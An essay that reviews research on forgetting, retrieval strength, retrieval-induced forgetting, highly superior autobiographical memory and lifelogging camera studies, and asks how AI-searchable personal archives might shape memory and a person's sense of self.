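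Anderson and Schooler thought that memory has this form because the world does, but they allowed that the match could be a coincidence, and one of their three sources was a single man's mailbox. *The environmental basis of memory* (2023) repeated the analysis with a much larger collection of tweets and Reddit comments and found much the same statistics, which supports the general idea. None of the existing mathematical models it tested predicted those statistics well. A revised model did better, partly because it accounted for how long a word had been in use.

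One theory holds that forgetting saves the mind the effort of searching through old memories. Software can search thirty years of email in a moment, so the theory gives little reason to delete a message from 2014. But somebody still has to read the results, and reading is as slow as it ever was. The theory therefore supports ranking old records low much more strongly than it supports deleting them.

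### Out of reach, but still there

Most people have failed to remember an old address, then recognised it at once on an envelope. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a theory to explain this sort of experience in 1992. As Bjork (2014) explains in *Forgetting as a Friend of Learning*, each item in memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how firmly the item is connected with everything else a person knows. Retrieval strength is how easily the person can reach it now, given the cues at hand, and only retrieval strength determines whether recall succeeds. An old friend's name or a language learned at school can have high storage strength and almost no retrieval strength. On this view, most everyday forgetting is a loss of access to memories that are still stored.

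The theory also explains why forgetting might help with learning. Studying something again adds more storage strength when its retrieval strength is low. Bjork borrows an example from the psychologist Larry Jacoby, in which a person adds 37, 15 and 12. If the same problem comes up again immediately, the person remembers the answer and does no adding. If enough time passes for the person to forget the answer, they have to add the numbers again and benefit from the practice.

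In an experiment that Bjork ran with Ted Allen in 1970, students saw three words and then repeated strings of digits aloud for a few seconds. They recalled 45% of the word sets after an easy version of the digit task and 32% after a hard version. On other trials, they saw the words again after the digit task and took a test later. Those who had done the hard task between the two viewings recalled 77%, against 70% for the easy task, so the interruption that caused more forgetting also led to better learning.

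Nobody can observe storage strength directly. Researchers infer it from how quickly a person relearns something or how well a hint works, so a memory that no hint revives could be lost or could still be recoverable with a better hint. The Bjorks also claimed that people lose access to memories because they learn and practise other things, not because of time alone. The software designer Andy Matuschak notes in *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition* that the 1992 chapter gave no data for this claim. The claim did follow a long tradition, and MacLeod, in *Interference theory*, still calls interference from other memories the major cause of forgetting.

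An archive contains an enormous number of records that can prompt recall. If the Bjorks are right, a 2014 email about a man's quarrel with his sister can restore his own memory of it, including parts that nobody wrote down, after years in which he could not have recalled it. People would welcome this more for memories of a holiday than of a funeral. The archive could also save him the effort of recalling anything, and Bjork reports that recalling something strengthens the memory more than rereading it does, especially if the recall is difficult. These experiments mostly used word lists and lasted minutes or hours, so they are only suggestive about memories that are ten years old.

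### Remembering one thing and losing another

Recalling some memories can cause people to forget others. Michael Anderson (a different psychologist from John Anderson) and the Bjorks demonstrated this in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (1994), using a three-stage procedure that hundreds of later experiments have copied. They first gave 36 students pairs of words to study, such as "fruit" and "orange", with six examples in each of eight categories. The students then practised recalling half of the examples from half of the categories, three times each, using hints such as "fruit, or–". After 20 minutes of unrelated reasoning problems, the students took a surprise test on all the pairs.

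Students recalled 73.6% of the words they had practised and 48.4% of the words in categories they had not practised at all. But they recalled only 37.5% of the unpractised words that shared a category with practised ones. Practising "orange" had made "banana" harder to remember than if they had practised no fruits at all. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting.

The simplest explanation is blocking, in which the strengthened words get in the way at the test. One version treats the chance of recalling a word as its share of the total strength in its category:

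chance of recalling "banana" = strength of "banana" ÷ total strength of all the fruits

If six fruits each have a memory strength of 1, the chance of recalling banana is one in six. If practice doubles the strength of three of the others, the total rises to nine and the chance of recalling banana falls to one in nine, even though the memory of banana itself hasn't changed.

The 1994 results did not fit this formula well. It predicts that obvious examples of a category should lose no larger a share of their baseline than obscure ones, but the obvious examples lost 28% and the obscure ones only 15%. Anderson prefers an explanation based on inhibition. When a student tries to recall "orange", the word "banana" also comes to mind, and the student's memory suppresses it so that the student can recall the right answer. Obvious examples come to mind more readily, so memory suppresses them more.

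Bäuml and Kliegl (2025) review the dispute in *Retrieval-induced remembering and forgetting*. Inhibition explains why the forgetting also appears when researchers use a fresh hint, such as "yellow" for banana, and why people recognise the neglected words less well even when they see them in full. It also explains why rereading the practised words usually does no harm, since reading a word doesn't require pushing competing words aside. But some more demanding exercises, in which people saw the target word and had to supply its category, also reduced recall of the neglected words. These exercises left recognition intact, as blocking would predict. Bäuml and Kliegl conclude that both processes contribute.

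Researchers took much longer to show the effect in memories of people's own lives. In earlier studies, people listed memories of their own, practised some, and then tried to recall the whole list. If they left one out, they might have forgotten only that they had listed it. Somos, Mazzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Be careful what you recall*, avoided this problem by staging the events to be remembered. Students at the University of Hull came to what appeared to be a team-building session and played ten games in each of two rooms. Two days later they wrote about five games from one of the rooms, three times each. After 20 minutes of Sudoku, they tried to name every game they had played.

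| Percentage recalled | Practised | Unpractised, same group | Unpractised, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, Anderson and colleagues | 73.6 | 37.5 | 48.4 |
| Real games, Somos and colleagues | 90.6 | 58.8 | 68.8 |

The loss was about ten percentage points in both experiments, or about half a game, since each group had only five games. The study had 32 participants and tested whether they could name a game, not whether they remembered what happened in it. It also could not separate inhibition from blocking. Still, it is good evidence that the effect extends beyond word lists.

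How long this forgetting lasts is less certain. Bäuml and Kliegl report that in many studies it disappeared within 24 hours. Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) found that it can last a week, but that it vanished when people saw the neglected items again from time to time during practice.

Suppose the man with the sister keeps telling friends the story of the funeral quarrel. These experiments suggest that practising this memory should make her kinder messages a little harder for him to recall, at least for a while. If his assistant shows him the old emails, he reads them without having to recall anything, which usually leaves related memories unharmed. Showing him the cottage invitation next to the accusation would come even closer to the condition in which Storm and colleagues saw no forgetting. On this evidence, retelling the story from memory may distort his picture of his sister more than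 searching for it does.

The age of the memory also matters. In most of these experiments, practice followed study within five minutes. When researchers wait between 20 minutes and seven days, Bäuml and Kliegl report, recalling part of the material often makes the rest *easier* to recall. They think recalling one item brings back the situation in which a person learned it, which then helps the person recall everything else from the same occasion. Rereading can also have this effect, though it is often weaker.

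The Hull students still forgot after a two-day delay. One possible reason is that their practice booklets named the room and building beside each game, which may have brought the original situation back to mind before they started recalling. Bäuml and Kliegl describe a similar reversal, in which selective recall caused forgetting again when people first spent a minute recalling their thoughts and feelings from before the study session. A photograph could presumably have the same effect as that minute of reflection, so an archive might make forgetting either more or less likely. The longest of these delays was a week, which is too short to support confident conclusions about a decade.

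### Details that get in the way

Blake Richards and Paul Frankland took their argument for forgetting from machine learning. In *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (2017) they proposed that the purpose of memory is to guide good decisions, and that keeping faithful records is useful only as far as it serves that purpose. A model with too much capacity can fit every quirk of its training examples and then do badly on new ones, a fault known as overfitting. Engineers often prevent it by adding a penalty to the quantity the model tries to minimise:

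total cost = prediction error + λ × (sum of squared connection strengths)

The larger λ (lambda) is, the more the model's overall score improves when its connections weaken. The model keeps connections that improve many predictions and loses those that explain only one odd case. Richards and Frankland suggested that the steady weakening of connections between brain cells has a similar effect. For example, a child who remembers only what several dogs had in common knows more about dogs than a child who remembers one dog in perfect detail.

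They also argued that forgetting makes an animal more flexible by removing outdated information. There is evidence for this in mice. Epp, Silva Mera and colleagues (2016) found that mice with extra cell growth in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, lost an old memory sooner and then learned something that contradicted it more easily. The software agents that Zhou and colleagues tested also had trouble with outdated memories.

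The evidence that forgetting prevents overfitting in people is weaker. Bjork describes experiments in which people learning to recognise painters' styles identified new paintings better after seeing the artists mixed together than after seeing one artist at a time. One proposed reason is that people forget the details of each picture before they see the same artist again, so they retain the style. Other researchers explain the result differently, and the question remains open.

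Only something that learns can overfit, so emails on a server do not change how their owner thinks about people until the owner reads them. Overfitting is a more direct concern for an assistant that treats one month as typical of a lifetime. A person who reread old quarrels every week might also begin to overfit, though the theory does not include an estimate of how much rereading it would take.

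### Forgetting on purpose

The forgetting described so far is unintentional. Michael Anderson and Collin Green tested whether people can also forget deliberately. In *Suppressing Unwanted Memories by Executive Control* (2001), participants learned pairs of unrelated words, such as "ordeal" and "roach". They then saw the first word of some pairs again, up to 16 times. For some of these words they had to think of the partner, and for others they had to keep the partner out of mind while looking at the word. The remaining pairs did not appear at this stage. Finally, participants tried to recall all the partners, including the ones they had been avoiding.

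Participants recalled fewer of the avoided words than of the words they had learned but not seen since. As in the work on retrieval-induced forgetting, this held even with a fresh hint such as "insect, r–", so people were not just following the earlier instruction to avoid the words. The procedure, known as think/no-think, set off a long argument about whether the effect is real.

Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues (2006) tried three times to reproduce the memory suppression effect and failed. Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues (2021) combined 25 studies in *Memory Suppression and Its Deficiency in Psychological Disorders* and found a small average effect in healthy people, 0.28 standard deviations, which publication bias may have inflated. Anxious and depressed people, who have the most reason to want the effect, showed less of it or none. Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023) then ran a preregistered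 replication with 150 people, fixing their methods and analysis in advance, and found effects of 0.03 and 0.06, indistinguishable from zero. They ran it online by video call, and a laboratory version might have turned out differently, but a technique that works only in a laboratory would still be too fragile to rely on heavily.

Results for distress have been more encouraging. In *Improving Mental Health by Training the Suppression of Unwanted Thoughts*, Mamat and Anderson (2023) trained 120 people in 16 countries online for three days. Some practised blocking out events they feared, and others neutral events. The fears became less vivid and less upsetting. Participants with worse symptoms tended to benefit more, and some improvements were still present three months later. The fears did not rebound, contrary to many therapists' view that pushing a thought away makes it return more strongly.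 That view owes much to Daniel Wegner's experiments in the 1980s, in which people tried not to think of a white bear.

This is one trial, run partly by the psychologist whose theory it supports. Participants practised suppressing thoughts about things they feared might happen, so it does not show that people can train themselves to forget a past event such as a divorce. But it is some evidence against the claim that suppression always backfires.

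The procedure also depends on showing the participant "ordeal" without "roach", which gives them a chance to keep the memory out of mind. An archive can remove that chance. A man who comes across his sister's name in a calendar can still try not to recall what she wrote in 2014. If his assistant mentions her name together with what she wrote, he is reminded of it before he can try.

### People who forget very little

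Jill Price's case comes closer than experiments lasting minutes to showing what happens to someone who keeps most of a lifetime's memories. In 2000 she wrote to James McGaugh, a memory researcher at the University of California, Irvine, for help with memories she described as "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". Parker, Cahill and McGaugh described her, under the initials AJ, in *A Case of Unusual Autobiographical Remembering* (2006). They once asked her without warning for the date of every Easter from 1980 to 2003. Within ten minutes she had written down all 24, with one mistake, and added what she had done on each day. The researchers could check many of her memories against diaries she had kept for more than twenty years.

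After news reports about her, other people contacted the laboratory, and the researchers named the ability highly superior autobiographical memory, or HSAM. LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues (2012) confirmed it in 11 people, who did better than others at remembering events and dates from their own lives but no better on most standard memory tests. In a later study, LePort and colleagues (2016) found that people with HSAM recalled about as many events from the previous week as a comparison group did, but more from a month, a year or ten years before. They seem to take in experience normally and then not forget it, so they are nearly the right people for testing what forgetting does.

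People with HSAM are not, as a group, in serious difficulty, which suggests that forgetting is not essential to ordinary thinking. Unlike Price, the actress Marilu Henner, who also has HSAM, describes her memory as a gift and has written a book encouraging other people to remember more. However, those with HSAM in the 2012 study scored higher than the comparison group on a questionnaire about obsessional habits. In the later study, those with stronger obsessional tendencies also gave more consistent accounts when they described the same events twice, a month apart.

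A comparison of 11 unusual people with their neighbours cannot show whether remembering everything makes people obsessive. It is at least as plausible that obsessiveness improves memory, since somebody who goes over the calendar every night will come to know it well. Some third cause could also produce both.

In *False Memories in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory Individuals*, Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013) tested how trustworthy these memories are by comparing 20 people with HSAM with 38 people of similar age and sex. After studying lists of related words, the two groups were about equally likely to falsely remember a word that fitted the theme but had never appeared. People with HSAM were also as likely as the others to say they had seen footage of a plane crash that nobody had filmed. After reading an account that contained errors about a set of photographs, they made more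 mistakes overall than the comparison group.

A person can remember a great deal accurately and still introduce errors each time they reconstruct the past. An external archive has a clear advantage here, because later conversations don't alter a stored email. The word-list results also bear on Richards and Frankland's theory. A person must grasp a list's theme to be fooled by it, which suggests that people with HSAM extract the gist as readily as others do, and that keeping the details has not stopped them generalising.

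Some healthy people have the opposite condition. *Severely Deficient Autobiographical Memory (SDAM) in Healthy Adults* (Palombo, Alain and colleagues, 2015) describes three people who knew facts about their own past but could not relive any of it. They had no known brain injury, did well on most cognitive tests and managed their lives competently. A person with this condition may know where a wedding was held and who came, but have no sense of having been there.

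These cases weaken the claim that a normal life requires vivid memories, much as the HSAM cases weaken the claim that it requires losing them. But they are poor evidence that forgetting is beneficial, because these people lack the experience of remembering. An archive cannot directly supply that experience. Such a person can use it to learn what happened at the wedding, while most other owners will feel something more when they look at the photographs.

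All these groups are small, and most of their members came forward themselves. Price wrote because she was suffering, and later volunteers had to notice an unusual ability and want researchers to examine it. One contented person with HSAM is enough to show that such a memory need not make its owner miserable, but these samples cannot show how often it does. They are even less informative about archive owners, who forget normally and can avoid looking at their records unless their software displays them unprompted. Better evidence would come from giving ordinary people a record of their days and observing how they use it, which lifelogging researchers have tried on a small scale.

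## What have lifelogging experiments found?

One of the first memory experiments with the SenseCam, the neck-worn camera that also supplied pictures to MyLifeBits, had a single participant, whom Hodges, Williams and colleagues (2006) call Mrs B in *SenseCam*. She was 63, and an inflammation of the brain in 2002 had damaged her hippocampus on both sides. She could usually remember parts of an outing for a couple of days, but after a week she remembered none of it.

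Mrs B wore the camera on nine occasions that she wanted to remember. Her husband wrote down the main points of each one, such as the ferry crossing and the light lunch on a trip to a hospital in Southampton. The next day he asked what she remembered, then went through the pictures with her up to three times while they talked about the day. He repeated this every two days for at least two weeks. The share of his points that she could recall nearly tripled over the two weeks.

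The couple then put the pictures away for a month. Later they took breaks of two and three months, reviewing the pictures before each one. At the last test she recalled 76% of the points, although some of the events were by then 11 months old. For three other events they tried a detailed written diary. She remembered those events only while they kept rereading it, and after a month's break she had forgotten them all. For two events they used no aid, and she recalled nothing after five days, even though her husband kept reminding her.

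She also mentioned things that no picture could show, such as somebody being rude to her or the food not tasting nice, which suggests she was recalling the events and not just the photographs. But her husband chose the points, marked the answers and knew which method he was testing. Browne, Berry and colleagues (2011), in *SenseCam improves memory for recent events and quality of life*, found a similar advantage in another patient, who six months later recalled twice as many details with pictures as with a diary. These two cases show that the method can work, but not how often it does.

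Mrs B's husband tested her without showing her the pictures. Going over them repeatedly with someone to talk to seems to have helped her remember. An AI assistant could lead the same kind of session, but she would not get that rehearsal from an assistant that only told her where she had eaten lunch.

### Remembering and knowing

Sellen, Fogg and colleagues (2007), in *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?*, tested 19 undergraduates with unimpaired memories. The students wore a SenseCam for two days and, for comparison, went without it for two days. The camera took an average of 643 pictures a day automatically, and the students took others by pressing a button.

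In the tests, a student spent two minutes writing down everything they could recall from half of one day. They then put ten pictures in order and had two more minutes to add to the account. For days without a camera, the pictures came from another student. The tests took place after about three and ten days, and ten of the students came back after four months.

The students also had to label each event "remember" if they could place themselves back in the scene, or "know" if they could tell it must have happened, as with a music lesson that always fell on a Tuesday.

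Students remembered more events after looking at their own pictures than after looking at another student's. This benefit seemed to shrink as the memories faded, though the decline fell just short of statistical significance. By contrast, students could still work out as much about their past from their own pictures after four months as after three days, while another student's pictures helped them less and less. As the delay grew, the camera increasingly helped students know about their past rather than relive it.

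Sellen and colleagues found that pictures taken automatically triggered more remembering than pictures students chose to take, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This is a point in favour of Bell and Gemmell's policy of recording without selecting.

Wearing the camera complicates these results, since students recalled more about the days they wore it even before they saw any pictures, partly because people had commented on the odd device round their necks. The researchers also could not verify the events that students reported, and at four months the students had seen the pictures before. *Memory for staged events* avoided the verification problem by having groups carry out a series of tasks that the researchers had set. It reports that people who looked at SenseCam pictures two weeks later recalled more details than people who simply thought about the event. The gain was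 similar for older and younger adults, so the pictures did not remove the younger group's advantage.

A person who reports more details is not necessarily reliving more of the event, since they can read some of the details off the picture. *A Critical Review of the Effects of Wearable Cameras on Memory* notes that memory researchers have long disagreed about whether any aid can bring back a memory that was otherwise lost. For the man with the sister, the four-month results suggest that old records of their father's funeral would tell him a great deal about the day without necessarily making him relive it. The Bjorks' theory is more hopeful, since it allows a good hint to revive a memory after many years. No camera study has run long enough to settle the question.

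### Can old pictures sharpen the mind?

A more surprising claim is that looking at pictures of one's own life improves mental performance in general. Silva, Pinho and colleagues (2013), in *Immediate Benefits of SenseCam Review on Neuropsychological Test Performance*, asked 15 younger adults, with an average age of 19, and 14 older ones, with an average age of 75, to wear the camera for three days and keep a diary for another three. Half the point of the design was that everyone did both, in varying order. After each period, the participants looked through the pictures or reread the diary and immediately took a set of standard tests, with these average scores:

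| Test | Older, after pictures | Older, after diary | Younger, after pictures | Younger, after diary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific memories from one's whole life | 19.1 | 12.6 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| Recalling a word list after a long delay | 13.1 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| Repeating strings of digits | 21.6 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 17.9 |
| Naming items in a category | 39.9 | 34.5 | 38.1 | 34.5 |
| Searching for symbols at speed | 26.7 | 29.1 | 43.3 | 41.9 |

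Both groups did better after the pictures on everything except tests of speed. In the first test, people heard a word such as "dog" and described a memory it brought to mind, from any time in their lives. With the pictures, the older adults scored almost the same as the younger adults.

These differences are large for three days with a camera, but there are reasons for caution. Nobody took the tests without reviewing anything first, so the gap may be due as much to the diary boring people as to the pictures stimulating them. Participants said the pictures made them feel more alert, more surprised and more excited. One of the researchers gave all the tests and could have known which condition each person was in. Because the tests followed straight after the review, the benefit could have worn off by the evening. A brief lift in alertness from an unfamiliar gadget would explain most of the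 results without any lasting change to memory.

### The cost of reviewing part of a day

Lifelogging cameras take too many pictures for anyone to review them all, so researchers have tried short reviews at the end of the day. In *The effects of end-of-day picture review* (2011), Finley, Brewer and Benjamin had undergraduates wear a SenseCam for five days. On two of those nights, the students viewed a random selection of that day's pictures. They took tests one, three and eight weeks later.

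Pictures from the days with a review looked more familiar to the students and prompted longer descriptions. These were the two most informative of six measures, though longer descriptions are not always more accurate. It made little difference whether the camera took pictures at fixed intervals or when its sensors detected a change.

A review that strengthens some memories might weaken others through retrieval-induced forgetting, in which practising "orange" makes "banana" harder to recall. Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward (2018), in *Towards Augmented Human Memory*, looked for this effect in six experiments at the University of Essex. In the first, students toured eight places on campus. At each one, a guide pointed out six objects and commented on each, for instance that a bench was one of 72 identical benches. Back in the laboratory, 40 of the students saw photographs of half the objects from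 half the places and tried to recall each object's name and the guide's comment. Later they listed all the objects they could remember.

In the second experiment, another 40 students chose and photographed their own objects to fit categories such as "something orange", and reviewed some of the pictures that afternoon. The fourth experiment used the same kind of hunt with 80 students, but changed how much of a category they reviewed. The percentages they recalled were as follows:

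| What students reviewed | Reviewed objects | Left out, same group | Groups not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tour, three objects in six, tested the same day | 79.8 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| The same tour, tested a week later | 65.8 | 40.4 | 44.1 |
| Own photos, three in six | 79.8 | 51.3 | 65.8 |
| Own photos, one in six, shown six times | 85.0 | 64.3 | 64.4 |
| Own photos, five in six, shown three times each | 76.6 | 55.0 | 68.1 |

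On the day itself, reviewing half of a group of pictures reduced recall of the other half by 7 to 15 percentage points. Reviewing a single picture did not reduce recall of the rest, while reviewing five out of six reduced recall of the remaining one by 13 points. The third experiment showed the same pattern with word lists. Practising one, three or five words out of six reduced recall of the others by 4, 6 and 20 points respectively. Additional repetitions improved recall of the practised words without further reducing recall of the others.

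A week after the tour, the students still remembered the reviewed objects much better, but the remaining gap of about four points for the neglected ones was no longer statistically significant. None of the other tour and photo experiments described here included a delayed test, so the harsher five-in-six schedule could still do lasting harm to memory of neglected objects.

These results are relevant to any software that makes highlights albums. If it picks five pictures from a day at the beach and leaves out a sixth, the moment in the sixth is most at risk of being forgotten, at least for a while. However, the students had to work at recalling each object, while someone flicking through an album is only looking at the pictures again, which usually doesn't harm related memories.

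Cinel and colleagues also considered whether people might want this effect. In the fifth experiment, 80 students marked three photos in each category "remember" and three "forget". Marking a photo "forget" did not by itself reduce recall; students recalled 47.1% of those photos, about the same as unmarked photos. But where they repeatedly practised the "remember" photos, they recalled only 39.4% of the "forget" photos. The sixth experiment found similar effects with a specific hint for each photo.

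A person could in principle use an archive this way to let a memory fade without deleting anything, by practising related memories. But the students were forgetting plastic objects and things that make a noise, on the same day they had photographed them. The effect may not extend to the memory of a years-old argument with a sister, which is likely to matter more.

### A month of automatic summaries

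In *Pixel Memories*, Elagroudy, Rzayev and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to what a commercial product might do. For a month, 11 people wore a clip-on camera that took a picture every 30 seconds. Software grouped each day's pictures into events, chose up to three from each event and turned them into a film lasting less than a minute, an idea the researchers called a "daily memory pill".

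Watching the films did not help participants remember more of their days or remember them more accurately. The software often found events that participants had forgotten, including some that mattered to them, but seeing the pictures did not bring back the memories. The films also did not detectably worsen participants' memory or make them remember only what the films contained.

The more successful reviews may have worked better because they took more effort. Mrs B talked through her pictures repeatedly, and the Essex students had to recall something about each one, while these participants only had to watch. Finley, Brewer and Benjamin's students could also see pictures during the measures that showed a benefit. With only 11 people, the trial could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

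It did find that people were poor judges of their own memories. More than 75% of the time, they overestimated how accurately they remembered, and watching the films did not change their confidence. This supports having a record to check, but a record can also mislead people by what it leaves out. Elagroudy and colleagues describe an experiment by Adams and colleagues in which eyewitnesses changed true testimony because they could find no supporting photo among those taken by their chest-mounted cameras. A personal archive has many more gaps than the record from a camera worn all day, so an assistant that reports finding no record of a real conversation could make its user doubt that it happened.

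### Does recording weaken memory?

Taking pictures might affect memory before anyone looks at them. In Linda Henkel's museum experiments (2014), people later remembered fewer objects, and fewer details about them, when they had photographed the objects whole than when they had only looked at them. The loss disappeared when people zoomed in on one part of an object, so photography need not impair memory if it makes people look closely.

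Soares and Storm (2018) found that the loss occurred even when people deleted the photo and so could not have counted on it. This casts doubt on the common explanation that people rely on the photo instead of their memory. Barasch, Diehl and colleagues (2017) found that when people could decide what to photograph, they remembered more of what they had seen but less of what they had heard.

The Essex campus tour included a comparison of this kind among four groups of 20 students. One group had no camera, one had a phone, one had a phone limited to 24 pictures, and one wore a camera that took pictures automatically. Those without a camera recalled slightly more, but the differences among the groups were not statistically significant. The guide named every object and showed its description on a sheet of paper, which may have kept everyone's attention on the tour whether or not they were taking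 pictures.

Storm and Stone (2015) found that people remembered a new file's contents better if they had saved the previous file before studying the new one. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable, or when the first file held too little to interfere with the second. Bush hoped the memex would give its owner a similar benefit on a larger scale.

In all of these experiments, people did the recording themselves or noticed it. The results therefore give little reason to think that an archive harms memory when it builds up unnoticed as people send messages and pay bills. They give more reason for concern about deliberate recording, such as photographing every course of a dinner.

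### What people do with the recordings

Laboratory tests measure whether recordings can help, but not whether people want them. In late 2005 Microsoft lent SenseCams to photography enthusiasts and other camera users in the United States, Japan and South Korea for a week or two. *Consumer Usage of a Digital Memory Device Prototype* (Chapman, Love and colleagues, 2010) reports on 25 of these people, one of whom did not complete the trial because the camera broke.

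Before trying the cameras, participants proposed serious uses such as monitoring employees or collecting evidence of an assault. In practice, they filmed a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant, a cat at home, a walk with the dog and a train commute. The Americans tried none of the uses they had predicted. The favourite films came from cameras left in one place, especially with music added. Chapman and colleagues concluded that consumers might care more about making an enjoyable story than retrieving facts.

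Afterwards, seven of nine Americans, four of eight Japanese and two of seven Koreans expressed some interest in buying such a device. Several Koreans still said they "just don't get" the need for it. One Japanese participant said his wife would not want him to use it, since other people might suspect him of taking improper pictures. Some Americans forgot they were wearing the camera and took pictures where they had not meant to.

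Microsoft had ties to much of this research. The teams led by Hodges and Sellen worked for the company, as did Chapman. It also helped pay for the end-of-day experiment and for the travel of one of Silva's co-authors. These ties make the lukewarm results of Microsoft's own consumer trial more convincing.

Sellen became one of the sharper critics of lifelogging. Sellen and colleagues had already argued that lifelogging devices capture cues that may or may not bring an experience back, rather than the experience itself. Sellen and Steve Whittaker later extended this into a case against total capture, the policy of recording everything in case it proves useful. They argued that designers should find out where memory fails people most and record for those situations. For example, notes linked to recordings of meetings had helped people write accurate minutes. People also have more trouble remembering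 what they intend to do than what they have done, which calls for timely reminders rather than a bigger archive.

Studies have found that people often make little use of the records they save. Petrelli and Whittaker (2010) asked people with large digital collections to choose the things in their homes that held memories for them, and less than 2% of the choices were digital. Owners of thousands of photos never opened most of them. Better search did not consistently lead people to search more. When Kalnikaite and Whittaker gave participants complete recordings of conversations, participants ignored the recordings if they thought they could remember unaided, and sometimes accepted a less accurate answer because it was quicker to get.

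AI search weakens one part of this case. If people avoid their archives because looking takes too long, they should consult them more once they can ask in a sentence. AI search does less to correct misplaced confidence, because somebody who feels sure that his sister never apologised has no reason to check. Participants in *Pixel Memories* were wrong about their own accuracy most of the time.

### Studies of archives with AI

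Studies using wearable cameras have remained small. For *Accuracy and completeness of autobiographical memory* (2024), Finley and Brewer had nine undergraduates wear cameras for two days, then let them use the pictures to correct what they had recalled. *Developing a Protocol Using Wearable Cameras for Memory Training with Older Adults* describes four pilot studies with 15 people in total. Neither paper involved a language model that could answer questions about a person's past.

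A limited search of research papers posted since June 2025 found no long study of people querying their own archives through an AI model. The closest match was *Tailored to you* (2026), in which people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot kept memories from one day to the next for some participants, started with answers from a survey for others, and had no personal information for the rest. The experiment can isolate the effects of a few days of chatbot memory, but it did not involve years of messages and photographs.

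Engineers have built more realistic tests for the software. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) uses records of real users' daily lives, and *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) concerns long-term archives that combine several kinds of media. Like the simulated year that Zheng and colleagues constructed, these benchmarks measure how well a system answers but not how asking it questions for a year affects a person.

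To find out, researchers could give one group an assistant with access to their archives and another group ordinary search, and follow both for at least that long. They would need to test people's memories without the archive, since testing how fast Mrs B could find a photograph would not have shown her progress. They would also have to include painful records, because the camera studies mostly covered outings, campus tours and ordinary student days, which few people have reason to forget.

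## How could a searchable past change a person's sense of self?

The camera studies tested whether people could recall a day out or an orange object. People also use their memories to decide what sort of person they are, and the most accurate memory is not always the best one for this purpose.

The psychologist Martin Conway described this process in his model, the self-memory system. One part, the working self, consists of a person's current goals and their picture of who they are. The other part is everything the person knows about their own life, from long periods such as the years in a first job to the sights and feelings of single moments. Conway thought people assemble a memory from this material each time they need one, and that the working self influences which pieces come to mind. A woman who considers herself patient will more easily recall the evening she spent helping a neighbour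 with a tax form than the afternoon she shouted at a plumber. Recalling that evening then strengthens both the memory and her belief that she is patient.

According to *Remembering Me* (Burkell, 2016), which draws on Conway, a life story has to meet two demands. Coherence means that the story supports the person's present idea of themselves, and correspondence means that it reflects what they actually experienced. These demands often conflict because some experiences don't fit the person's present idea of themselves.

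Dan McAdams, another psychologist, calls the resulting story a narrative identity. It links the past a person remembers to the future they expect, and they revise it throughout their life. Particular events seem to matter to this story. *Digging deep into depression* (Kuyken, 2006) invites readers to think of a quality that defines them and then a specific time and place that shows it. Most people can do this, and it gives them a sense of having been the same person all along. But vivid memories cannot be essential, because the people described earlier who cannot relive any of their past still know who they are.

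### Looking down on one's old self

People tend to revise the story of their past in their own favour. Wilson and Ross (2001), in *From chump to champ*, proposed that people maintain a good opinion of themselves partly by criticising their past selves, a theory known as temporal self-appraisal.

One of Wilson and Ross's six studies compared how people rated themselves at the time with how they later rated the same earlier self from memory. Suppose a student rates her social confidence 6 out of 10 in September and 6 again in the spring, but in the spring she remembers her September self as a 5. She now believes she has improved, although the ratings she made at the time show no change. Participants in the study were likewise more critical of their past selves in retrospect, even when their earlier ratings showed that they had not improved.

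In two other studies, people thought they had improved more than their acquaintances or siblings had over the same period. This counts against the simpler explanation that people expect everyone to get better with age.

The effect may not be universal. *Change Over Time*, a paper on a college psychology website, tested for it over a gap of three and a half months and found that people rated their past and present selves equally. *Cultural Discrepancies in Self-Appraisals* notes that Wilson and Ross's participants were Western.

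The motive is also in dispute. Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024), in *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, start from the observation that good qualities are common while bad ones are more varied. What a person has in common with their past self will therefore tend to be good, while the differences will more often involve faults. If so, people could find faults in their old selves without wanting to flatter their present selves.

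### The argument that a full record hinders change

The student's September rating is a small personal archive, and it contradicts her. Burkell, an information scientist at Western University in Canada, thinks large archives could do this to a whole life story. People make an identity by selecting from what they remember. "We need to gloss, forget, emphasise," Burkell said in a 2017 interview with Western University. To change, people have to select differently, which is easier once the parts that no longer fit have faded. Burkell quotes the social theorist Paul Connerton, who wrote that what people allow themselves to forget "provides living space for present projects". Digital records do not fade, and any detail in them could return as a memory.

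In *Dredging Up the Past*, a paper on lifelogging, the legal philosopher Anita Allen (2008) warned that people who were always making multimedia presentations about themselves might become self-absorbed and attach too much importance to details they would otherwise have let pass. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, whose book *Delete* proposes expiry dates for data, fears that complete records will keep people tied to things they did long ago, however much they have changed since.

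Burkell also argues that an archive can support too many stories about a person. Malte Spitz, a German Green politician, published his mobile phone records in 2011, and the newspaper site Zeit Online turned them into a map of where he had walked, travelled, worked and slept. Spitz would presumably call himself a committed environmentalist. A critic could pick out every journey that did not fit that description and use only true facts to portray him as a different man. Later readers might also judge his choices by standards that nobody held at the time.

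### What people do with evidence against them

The argument depends on the idea that people need to forget in order to change, which research on temporal self-appraisal gives some reason to doubt. Wilson and Ross's participants remembered their former selves and used them as a contrast with who they had become. A man who has been sober for ten years may often tell the story of his worst night because it shows how much he has changed, and a record of that night would support his story. Records are a greater threat to people who wrongly believe they have changed.

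A record that contradicts someone's memory may not force them to give up a belief about themselves. Wilson, in *How do people's perceptions of their former selves affect their current self-appraisals?*, describes how people can protect their view of themselves by lowering their opinion of the past self, feeling further away from it, or changing how much they think a quality matters. A student who finds her confidence rating from September can no longer tell herself that it was a 5, but she can still feel that September was long ago or decide that confidence matters less than she thought.

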